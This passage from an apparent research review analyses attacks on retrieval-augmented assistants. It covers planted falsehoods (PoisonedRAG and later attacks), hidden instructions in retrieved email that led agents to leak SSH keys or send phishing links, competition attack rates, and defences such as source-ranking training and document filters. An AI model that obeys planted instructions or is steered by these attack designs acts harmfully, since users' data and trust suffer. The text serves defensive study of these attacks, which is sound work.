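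A direct test would put the same rule in the system instructions and in a retrieved page, alongside a planted instruction. It would measure how often a model obeys each one, before and after training to resist instructions in documents. If this training conflicts with putting rules in retrieved text, it should reduce obedience to the operator's page as well as to the planted text, but leave obedience to the system instructions unchanged.

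The conflict may be milder for pages that describe a policy without giving orders. If a page states that the shop's staff do not advise on legal disputes, the experiments on contradictory facts suggest that the assistant would usually report this. It is less certain that the assistant would stop giving such advice itself. A model that ignores commands in documents might still follow the example of worked cases, but this is also untested.

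Operators can avoid the problem by keeping rules in a separate store. Code can search that store and copy the results into the system instructions, while customer reviews and web pages still arrive as retrieved passages. If developers train the model to give the operator's instructions priority over text in documents, it can follow the shop's rule and ignore the review.

The rule store is therefore much more sensitive than the rest of the corpus. A false rule in it reaches the model with the operator's authority, while a false statement in an ordinary page competes with other passages and with what the model learned in training. Only people allowed to change the assistant's instructions should be able to edit the store. A company wiki that every employee can edit may be acceptable as a source of facts but would be a poor place to keep rules. The code must also never copy passages from the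 ordinary corpus into the system instructions, because that would give text such as a customer's review the operator's authority.

Restricting who can write to the store does not ensure that the system finds the right rule. The search depends on the customer's question, and a customer who words it unusually, by accident or on purpose, may get an answer produced without the relevant rule. If the model has to call a look-up tool, it may not search at all. An operator should therefore keep any rule that must always apply in the system instructions, and use retrieval for the many rules that matter only occasionally.

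## Experiments with planted falsehoods

A false page in the shop's corpus can mislead a customer only if the retriever returns the page and the model repeats its false claim. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

They also tested texts designed only to be retrieved or only to produce the false answer. On one set of questions about Wikipedia, text written only to match the question filled all five retrieved places but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Plausible false text with nothing added to help it rank filled about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Text designed for both purposes produced it 97% of the time.

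On a second set of questions, the plausible text ranked high enough without help and succeeded every time. An honest mistake on a page might have a similar effect, so checking pages for accuracy gives an operator some protection against both planted falsehoods and honest mistakes.

### Five planted passages per question

Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG, an attack in which the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds five short passages to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model, and in the harder version cannot inspect or query the retriever either.

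Zou and colleagues used two Wikipedia corpora, of 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, and a web corpus of 8.8 million. For each corpus, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the harder version of the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions.

They counted a reply as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere, so a reply that mentioned the answer to reject it could also count. When they read five models' replies themselves, the success rates ranged from five percentage points lower to one point higher than with the original method.

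The set-up also favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker planted five. Planted text made up 89% to 100% of the retrieved passages, depending on the corpus. The model usually received several sources that agreed with one another and few or no genuine pages, which resembles Xie and colleagues' experiment with fluent false passages. The more surprising result is that five short passages could outrank millions of others.

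Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 retrieved passages, so the five planted ones made up at most a tenth of what the model read. The genuine passages helped, but GPT-3.5 still gave the false answer to 67%, 87% and 64% of the questions in the three sets.

### One or two passages that sound natural

An attacker who can add one page to a corpus may be unable to add five, and five pages that repeat the same false claim are easier to notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Three studies from 2026 used similarly few planted texts.

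In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one passage that presented the false answer as a recent update. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted two passages that implied the false answer only when the model read them together. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one passage and required it to read like ordinary text. The table shows what each attacker could do and how often the main attack succeeded.

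| Study | Planted per question | The attacker's access | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | None to the assistant | Four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) | 61% to 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Can question the assistant and read its replies | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% to 90% |
| Qian | 1 | Has a copy of the retriever | Llama-2-7B | 55% to 58% |

The tests differed too much for these success rates to be comparable. In their main tests, Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages relevant to their questions. For one set of questions, the corpus held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was planted. The largest corpus in the main tests had 9,139 genuine passages, and the success rate was lowest there, at 61% to 63%. Those figures are probably a better guide to a real corpus, although that test also used different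 questions.

Zhang and colleagues gave the model ten passages from corpora of millions, with at most two of the ten planted. Their attack is a deliberate version of the composition problem. On one set of questions, it succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini but 46% against the much smaller Llama-2-7B, probably because the larger model was better at drawing the intended conclusion. A stronger model may therefore be easier to mislead in this way.

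However, their attacker could test the planted text on the assistant and adjust it for each question. Without that adjustment, the attack's success rate against Gemini fell to between 22% and 65%. An attacker who publishes a web page and waits for a company's assistant to find it may not be able to test and adjust the text in this way.

Qian's figures are lower partly because GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer. Under a scoring rule like PoisonedRAG's, the 57.5% success rate on the main set of questions would have been 68.9%. Some failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model relied on what it had learned in training.

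Two of these studies also limited PoisonedRAG to one planted passage per question. The attack then succeeded 48% of the time in Qian's main test and 22% to 46% of the time in Lu and colleagues' tests. The original success rates of around 90% therefore depended heavily on planting as many passages as the system retrieved.

### Where a planted page fails

Qian reports enough detail to separate the three steps a planted text has to pass: admission, retrieval and adoption. Admission was certain because the researcher put the pages in the corpus, so dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate gives an estimate of adoption. The table shows this estimate for four ways of searching a corpus of 361,000 passages.

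| Search | Planted page in the top five | Attack succeeded | Adopted if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Embeddings and keywords | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Embeddings, then a reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| All three | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

Better searching kept more planted pages from reaching the model. When a planted page did reach it, the model adopted the falsehood about three in four times, whatever the search method.

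The estimate assumes that a reply counts as a success only if the retriever returned the planted page. But when Qian left the false claim out of the planted pages, the judge still counted 21.3% of the replies as successes, so the true adoption rates are probably lower than estimated.

Qian also varied the size of the corpus from 100,000 to 21 million passages. At the largest size, the planted share of the corpus was about 200 times smaller, but the success rate fell by less than a third, from 59.8% to 41.5%. This supports the earlier argument that a planted page competes mainly with pages on the same subject.

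The missing factor is admission. Ten annotators rated passages for how suspicious they seemed, and their combined ratings flagged 14.7% of Qian's planted passages, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of genuine ones. Suppose an operator used all three search methods and rejected every flagged page. If the pages that passed were as effective as the rest, the attack would succeed

0.853 × 0.547 × 0.759 ≈ 35% of the time

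This is only a small improvement on 41.5%, and the operator would lose about one genuine page in fourteen. But the annotators judged how the passages sounded and did not check whether they were true. An editor who compared a claimed return period with the shop's actual policy should do far better. If one planted page in a hundred got past that editor, the success rate would be about 0.4%.

### Small chunks and rerankers

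Many attack experiments retrieve whole planted passages and skip reranking. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. They tested PoisonedRAG and two later attacks on six models, first with retrieval alone and then with documents cut into chunks and reranked.

PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% to 93% of the time with retrieval alone, but only 12% to 17% with chunking and reranking. Success rates for the strongest of the older attacks fell to between 27% and 37%.

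There are two reasons for this. Cutting up a document can separate the words that match the question from those that support the false answer. To measure this loss, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document:

signal retained = best chunk's similarity to the question / whole document's similarity to the question

When PoisonedRAG's documents were split into 128-character chunks, they typically retained 32% of their signal. Rerankers then cause further losses because they process the question and the chunk together, and score a chunk higher if it clearly answers the question by itself.

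Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of pipeline. Each part of the planted document makes sense and supports the false answer on its own. The attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time against chunking and reranking, so these steps gave little protection once the attacker planned for them. However, the attacker needs either a reranker similar to the operator's or access to the scores from the operator's reranker. Success fell to about 56% when the researchers removed the part of the design that took the reranker into account.

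Ordinary systems may have less protection than the first half of this result suggests. The chunks were 128 to 512 characters long, while OpenAI's default of 800 tokens is several times longer than the largest. PoisonedRAG's original passages contained about 30 words of false text and would usually fit whole into an 800-token chunk. An operator could choose smaller chunks for security, but these would also separate genuine answers from their headings and exceptions.

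The details of the second half are also uncertain. According to the paper's text, removing another part of the new attack causes a fall of 19 points, but its table shows a fall of about 49.

Qian's experiments found smaller effects. A reranker lowered the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%, and redesigning the attack around that reranker raised it to 51.2%. Both studies suggest that reranking helps, but less against attackers who plan for it. The size of the effect differs widely between the studies, probably because they used different planted texts and chunks.

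### Adding keyword search

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, studied hybrid search, which gives each document a weighted average of two scores:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

Suppose a planted page scores 0.9 for meaning but 0.1 for keywords, while a genuine page scores 0.8 and 0.7. With embeddings alone (α = 1), the planted page ranks first. At α = 0.7, the planted page scores 0.66 and the genuine page scores 0.77. An attack tuned only to the embedding model can therefore rank below a page that uses the customer's words.

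Thornton's attack used a pair of planted documents. The main test ran it 50 times on a corpus of 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. With embeddings alone, the system retrieved both documents in 19 runs (38%). With hybrid search, it never retrieved both at any of the three weights tested.

A second attack, designed to raise both scores, got both documents retrieved in all 25 runs at every weight. Thornton reports a lower success rate, 20% to 44%, because the attack also had to stay hidden, which meant the documents could not appear too often for harmless questions. Thornton compares this range with the original attack's 38%, but that figure covers retrieval alone. By the stricter test, which includes staying hidden, the original attack succeeded in 3 of 50 runs (6%).

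On either measure, the informed attacker did better against hybrid search than the original attacker did against embeddings alone. The second test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, which gave the planted pair far less competition, so the comparison doesn't show that hybrid search made the system weaker. But the fall from 38% to zero applies only to attackers who ignore keywords.

Like Thornton's attack, Qian's was not designed for keyword search, but adding keyword search lowered retrieval of Qian's planted pages only from 76.8% to 68.1%. Those pages were natural text on the subject of the question, so they probably already contained many of the right keywords. Thornton's attack was also harder to carry out because it required the system to retrieve two documents rather than one.

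The choice of corpus also affected the success rate, partly because of how success was defined. On a sample of Wikipedia, Thornton's original attack got both documents retrieved in all 25 runs, but its success rate was zero because the documents also appeared for most harmless questions and so failed the test for staying hidden. The planted text still reached the model when someone asked the target question, so this failure would help an operator only if someone were watching for documents that appear unusually often.

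Thornton also tried three attacks on 156,777 pages of a security company's documentation. Documents written for a different corpus were never retrieved. Documents tuned to the company's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three cases. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that an attacker who knows the system has a large advantage.

### Differences between models

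To compare models, Thornton skipped retrieval and put the planted pair directly into the context with five genuine documents. The planted text recommended unsafe security practices, and the attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained them. Across 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time with GPT-5.3, 53.3% with GPT-4o, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4.

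There were so few scenarios that each one changes a model's failure rate by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.3 failed in 7 and Claude in 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 25% to 70% for GPT-5.3 and 70% to 99% for Llama 4, so even the size of the gap between the lowest and highest failure rates is uncertain. GPT-5.3 also ran at a higher randomness setting because its provider required it.

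The models' ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The experiment's rule matched patterns and words, so it may have failed answers that repeated the planted advice but warned against it. When another model judged whether the answers were unsafe, it flagged 1 of Claude's 15 answers, 5 of GPT-5.3's and 14 of Llama 4's, making Claude the safest by that measure. An operator choosing between the models would need to decide whether repeating bad advice with a warning counts as a failure.

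These rates measure only adoption. Multiplying them by the 38% retrieval rate would be wrong because the retrieval test and the model test used different scenarios, and the pages easiest to retrieve may be more or less convincing than the others.

### One question or a whole topic

Most of these attacks target a question the attacker knows in advance. Xu and colleagues distinguish them from attacks with a broader target, such as every future question about a brand. In their survey, 31 of 64 attack papers have a broad target, although this count includes attempts to extract a private corpus. Only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers address such targets.

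An attack on one question can still work after some rewording of the question. In Qian's main test, the model endorsed the false answer 57.5% of the time, and it did so across three other wordings 38.9% of the time. But such an attack usually has no effect on questions about other subjects.

Broader attacks try to make documents rank highly for questions that nobody has written yet. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an attack that aims to change the opinions an assistant expresses about a topic. An opinion doesn't have to contain a false statement that an editor could catch. Yang and colleagues' experiment with accurate but one-sided documents suggests an attacker might not need any falsehoods.

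For most operators, the broader kind of attack probably matters more. Suppose ten customers a month ask one question and an attack on it succeeds 60% of the time, producing six false answers. An attack on the whole topic that succeeds only 5% of the time would produce 50 false answers if a thousand customers a month asked about that topic. It would also be harder to notice, because most answers would look normal.

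The exceptions are single questions on which a lot depends, such as the dose of a medicine or the bank account for a payment. An operator can list many of these, check the answers regularly, and have ordinary code supply a fixed answer where possible. This list won't reveal an attack on a topic. To detect one, the operator needs to sample real questions and look for changes across many answers, as Xu and colleagues' distinction implies.

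### The assumption of write access

In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted text where the system or the model would read it. Lu and colleagues say their study does not cover whether a real system would let an attacker add a document. Thornton assumes that the defender has no way to keep documents out of the corpus. The published success rates therefore apply only after admission control has failed, and they do not measure how often it fails.

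An admission rate near one may be realistic for assistants that search public sources, but not for the shop with 200 pages written by its own staff.

Qian studied admission in a small, simplified exercise with 150 passages. Reviewers judged 78% of the planted passages likely to survive review, but Qian warns against treating this as evidence about real review. A realistic test would involve submitting planted pages through an operator's normal process, with editors who know the subject and can remove a page later, and counting how many remained when a customer asked the question.

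Such a test might also find that a planted page is hard to get into a small, closed corpus but easily dominates once it is there. Qian's attack worked best in the smallest corpus, where it had the fewest competing pages. If a shop has one official page about returns, a planted page on the same subject competes only with that page.

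## Experiments with instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its basic design makes it follow some parts and only read the others. Most other software keeps instructions and data apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the search command and the customer's name separately, so a command typed into the name field never runs. Developers of language models put special markers between the parts of the context, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn their meaning in training.

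How a model should respond to an instruction in a document depends on who wrote it and what the user has asked for, as well as its wording. Suppose a passage tells the reader to send a copy of the receipt to a certain address. If the passage comes from the shop's returns policy, the assistant should report the instruction to the customer. If the user has asked the assistant to carry out the steps in the passage, it should send the receipt. If a stranger wrote the passage in a product review, the assistant should do neither. A model that ignored every command in every document would be useless for many tasks, so training has to teach it whose commands to follow, and it may learn this imperfectly.

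Planted instructions can also do harm that planted falsehoods can't. An assistant that can send email or run code may act on a planted instruction the first time it reads it, whatever the customer asked, and nobody can recover data it sends outside the company. A false page about returns, by contrast, misleads the customers who ask about returns, and they can still check what they read.

### Whether the search returns the instruction

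A search based on a question about headsets is unlikely to return an instruction to forward someone's files, because the two have little in common. Many tests of indirect prompt injection did not examine whether a search would retrieve the attacker's text. In one common set-up, the user asks the assistant to deal with the latest email, which is from the attacker.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, included the search step in their experiments. They used 11 standard collections of documents, the largest with 8.8 million, and took 100 ordinary questions from each. For each question they added one planted text and checked whether it appeared among the five passages the search returned. Text that consisted only of instructions never appeared in any collection, but text tuned for retrieval appeared nearly every time in most collections and usually more than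 80% of the time in the hardest ones. Tuning the text for one question cost as little as $0.21.

The comparison of eight embedding models used only one collection, of financial questions. The search returned the tuned text every time with seven of the models and 90% of the time with OpenAI's. Newer and larger models were no safer.

Attacks succeeded less often when the collection held more good pages on the subject, but the collection's size made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured how similar the fifth-best genuine document was to the question, since a planted text must score higher than that document to be retrieved. In the largest collection, this similarity averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 when it failed. Several strong pages on a subject therefore give an operator some protection there, for the same reason that planted falsehoods work best on subjects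 that few other documents cover.

The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the operator uses. When the researchers tuned a text on one model and tried it on another, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Rewording the question before the search lowered the text's retrieval rate by less than 10 percentage points in most collections, and did not lower it when the attacker had planned for the rewording.

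All these searches used only embeddings. In the experiments by Qian and by Nie and colleagues, keyword search and reranking kept out some planted falsehoods, but were less effective when the attacker had planned for them. They might also keep out some documents with hidden instructions.

In these results, a bare instruction left on a page is almost never retrieved, so the earlier tests that assumed retrieval greatly overstate the danger it poses. Their assumption is nearly correct when the attacker tunes the text to be retrieved. An instruction inside an otherwise useful page probably falls somewhere in between, because the rest of the page would help it rank.

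### From one email to a stolen key

Chang and colleagues then tested whole systems on a real archive of company email. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten questions from one employee's past email, such as how a certain kind of deal gets confirmed, and planted one email for each question. The attacker aimed to make the assistant run a program that would send out the employee's SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers.

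The attack succeeded in 2% to 4% of trials when a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, and in up to 80% when several GPT-4o agents shared it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the program had received it from another agent, without the email or the employee's question, so nothing it received made the program look suspicious. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer ones should do better, but dividing the work among agents may well make them more vulnerable too.

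The single agent was less cautious with a different planted email, sending a phishing link to all the employee's contacts in at least 92% of trials. Sending email was part of its normal work, whereas running an unfamiliar program looked dangerous. A model's resistance to one kind of instruction can therefore be a poor guide to its resistance to another.

The researchers also ran the test in the older way, with the instruction placed directly in the context. GPT-4o's team of agents leaked the keys in 58% of these trials, a lower rate than with the tuned text, so assuming retrieval seems to have understated the danger. But with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the tuned text led to fewer leaks, 36% or 42% compared with 54% when the instruction was already in place. Each figure rests on only 50 trials, and the results varied a lot between runs. The safest reading is that tuning a text for retrieval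 can make a model either more or less likely to follow the instruction in it.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest body of evidence on newer models comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

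Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of what the agent would read. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the participant writes one of the messages. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). These rates would be higher if an attack didn't have to be hidden to count as a success. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the other criteria. The 16% figure is more relevant to an operator who worries mainly about data leaving the company, since a customer who learns of the leak afterwards can't undo it.

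Other features of the competition push the rates up. The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the planted text was certain to reach the model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The competition measured only adoption, one of the three steps a planted text has to pass.

More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are. Claude and GPT models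 all had low rates, and within the Claude family the rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest.

### What a low rate means against a persistent attacker

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts. At 0.5%, reaching better than even odds takes 139 attempts, and 200 attempts give a 63% chance. A program that writes the attempts automatically can easily make 200.

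Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. The formula would predict 79% after only eight attempts. Persistence still raised the attacker's chances more than fourfold, and even with Anthropic's extra safeguards the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Claude Opus 4.5's results in the competition were similarly uneven. Across about 12,000 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

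The rate per attempt also depends on both how hard it is to find a working attack and how well the attack works once found. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition. Those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model beat the same model again at least half the time, even though such attacks had been very rare among all the attempts. The 0.5% rate therefore applies to an attacker who is still searching for a working attack, and 50% or more is a better estimate for one who already has it.

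An attacker can do that searching elsewhere, because anyone can rent access to most commercial models, practise in private and plant only the version that works. The operator would see one odd page and none of the failed attempts. The attacker may not need to practise on the same model, because the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Weaker models are much less useful for practice, since none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

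### Results from later in 2026

The models have improved since the competition. In a June 2026 system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an external test by Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, attacks that adapted to the model during coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, the version on general release, and 2.09% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

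TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The second case is the relevant one for an assistant that retrieves documents.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It tested the company's own model, Beam, and ten other open-weight models in the same software on two sets of tasks. Every model was given the same planted message, which posed as the user and asked the agent to pursue the attacker's goal. The table shows how often seven of the models did so, with and without a short policy in the developer's instructions telling the agent to treat whatever its tools return as data.

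| Model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
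| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.0%) and Claude Fable 5 (0.41%) come from different tests, so they don't show that DeepSeek resists injection better. DeepSeek faced a single fixed message, while Claude faced an attacker who adjusted the attack and could try 200 times per scenario. Gray Swan's test of Beam was similar to Claude's, with an automated attacker that also had up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios, which covered several kinds of harm, including injection.

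A model can also score well because it completes few tasks of any kind. In the second set, Nemotron 3 Ultra, another of the models tested, followed the planted message only 4.6% of the time, but it completed just 22% of its tasks even without an attack. An attack can do damage without reaching its goal. In the first set, Inkling completed 84% of the users' tasks normally and 51% when a planted message was present.

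Slightly newer models than these have since come out, including the upgrade Anthropic describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Training that ranks instructions by source

Developers can teach a model to rank the sources of its instructions. A typical ranking puts the developer's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's requests. Text from a document or tool has no authority of its own, though the model may use the information in it.

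The developer teaches the ranking by writing training examples in which the sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains an order to do something else. The developer pairs a response that summarises the page with one that obeys the order, then trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Over many such examples, the markers between parts of the context begin to affect what the model obeys. The training also needs examples in which the lower-ranked text is harmless and useful, or the model may learn to ignore documents altogether.

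Ordinary training to follow instructions can make a model easier to hijack. In Chang and colleagues' tests of open models, those with this training were generally more vulnerable than those without it, because they also followed the attacker's instructions more faithfully. A model has to learn which instructions to ignore at the same time as it learns to follow instructions.

Gains between model versions give a rough idea of what developers have achieved. On one set of 2,679 attacks from the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were chosen this way. Even if all 369 worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed on about 36% of the rest. Failure rates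 also fell from 17.9% to zero between DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, and from 2.09% to 0.41% between two Anthropic models. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training models to rank sources, because developers change many things between versions.

Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't guarantee strong resistance, either. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically for this purpose, but it was one of four open-weight models in the competition, a group that was generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models. The training may still have helped, but the competition didn't include the same model without it for comparison.

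The policy in the Beam tests gives a cleaner measurement because the model is the same with and without it. Adding a few sentences to the developer's instructions cut Inkling's failure rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. It seems Inkling could already tell the tool's output from the developer's text but had not learned to act on the difference without being told. GPT-OSS-120B improved less and still obeyed the planted message 11.6% of the time in the second set of tasks. The policy's effect on ordinary tasks ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 6.6.

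Such a policy is attractive because an operator can add it without access to the model's training. But the planted message was the same with and without the policy, and an attacker who knew about the policy would write a different message. Under such a policy, the assistant is also supposed to ignore rules the operator has placed in retrieved pages, which is another reason to keep those rules in the system instructions.

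### How much depends on the model

The competition and the Beam tests both gave different models the same kind of planted text, so the differences between models measure how much their training matters. In the competition, the highest rate was 17 times the lowest. In the Beam tests without the policy, rates ranged from zero to 43.4% on the first set of tasks and from zero to 45.4% on the second.

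Curation lowers the chance that a hidden instruction reaches the model, which is separate from the chance that the model follows it. Suppose a shop lets its assistant search customer reviews, and an attacker posts one with a hidden instruction that the search is certain to return. At the competition's rates, the attack would succeed 8.5% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an editor catches nine in ten such reviews, the rate falls to 0.85%. If the shop instead leaves the reviews unchecked and switches to Claude Opus 4.5, it falls to 0.5%. Switching models therefore helps slightly more than screening the reviews in this example, and doing both lowers the rate to 0.05%.

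If the attacker has practised enough that the planted review works half the time even on the better model, switching models no longer offers much protection, whereas the editor still cuts the risk to 5%. Planted commands may also be easier for the editor to spot than planted falsehoods, because a command addressed to an AI assistant is out of place in a headset review, while a wrong return period looks like any other. This depends on the editor seeing all the text the model will read.

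Models differ far more in whether they obey planted instructions than in whether they believe planted facts, and they are much better at resisting the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence 99% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, obeyed planted instructions in 1.0% of the attempts in the competition. The two tests differ in most other ways too, but their design is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A likely reason is that an assistant has to believe its documents in order to be useful, but seldom needs to obey them. Developers can therefore train a model to resist commands without making it much less useful, whereas a model that doubted every fact it retrieved would be useless. The operator's choice of documents has the most influence on what the assistant believes, but the developer's training has more influence on whose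 instructions it follows.

That division holds only for text that passes through the corpus. If an assistant also reads incoming email or opens web pages, the admission factor is close to one, however well the corpus is curated. Its safety then depends on the model's training and on the surrounding software, which can mark outside text as untrusted and limit the actions that text can trigger.

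## Tests of document filters and of voting across passages

An operator can try to keep a planted page from affecting answers by screening documents before adding them to the collection, screening the passages a search returns, or having the model answer from each passage separately and combining the answers. If the assistant still gives a false answer, the operator can trace it to the page responsible and delete that page.

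Xu and colleagues found only four papers mainly about defending the corpus before retrieval, compared with 42 mainly about attacking it at that stage. Two of the four use methods that trace bad answers back to their source. The other two use methods that record or control where documents come from, without assessing their content.

### Screening at admission

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a filter that checks each document before it enters the index. It combines three suspicion scores, based on whether the document repeats a question word for word, whether its embedding is unusual, and how natural the text is. Two more checks run when someone asks a question. One reorders the retrieved passages by how trustworthy the system rates them, and the other has three models from different companies answer and vote.

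The researchers tested this on 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, using the original planted texts from PoisonedRAG. The attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it. They then removed the question from the start of each planted document and added a plausible title, leaving the false text unchanged. All 500 documents they tried passed the guard. On the same corpus, the revised attack succeeded 62% of the time with all three checks running and 56% with none. The attacker needed only a description of how the guard worked, not access to the system.

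All three scores depend on how a document looks, and a fluent false page looks much like a true one. Small edits to genuine pages are even harder to catch. Mohanty and colleagues describe a separate project, RAGShield, in which an insider changes a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit hardly changes the page's embedding, so a filter that relies on embeddings can't detect it. RAGShield extracts the numbers and compares them with a register built from several sources. A shop could do the same for prices and return periods, because it already knows the correct values.

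### Screening the retrieved passages

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) screens passages after the search. It first sorts the passages' embeddings into two clusters. An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually generates them all in the same way, so their embeddings tend to be close together. The system then measures how much wording the passages in a suspicious cluster share. It discards the cluster if they share a lot, but keeps it if they share little, because the cluster then probably includes genuine passages.

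Next, the model writes its own passage based on its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It groups the passages that agree and discards those that seem irrelevant or malicious. Finally, it chooses whether to base its answer on the documents or on its training.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two documents. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 54% with clustering alone and 13% with the whole system. Clustering alone helped little because a single planted passage has no other planted passages to cluster with.

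Most of the protection therefore came from the later steps, which use the model's trained knowledge. The model could answer 57% of these questions correctly with no documents. It would have no trained knowledge of a particular shop's returns policy. A system that checks documents against trained knowledge may also reject a correct page about something that has changed since training.

### Clues in the test passages

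Many filters have done well in tests partly because the planted passages were easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences. In at least 8, the planted passages contained the target question word for word, because PoisonedRAG's code puts the question at the start of each one. In another 5, the passages stood out by their length or repetition.

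The researchers deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them. The table shows how several filters performed before and after this change.

| Filter | Planted passages missed, with question | Planted passages missed, question deleted | Genuine passages rejected, with question | Genuine passages rejected, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
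| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG, contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
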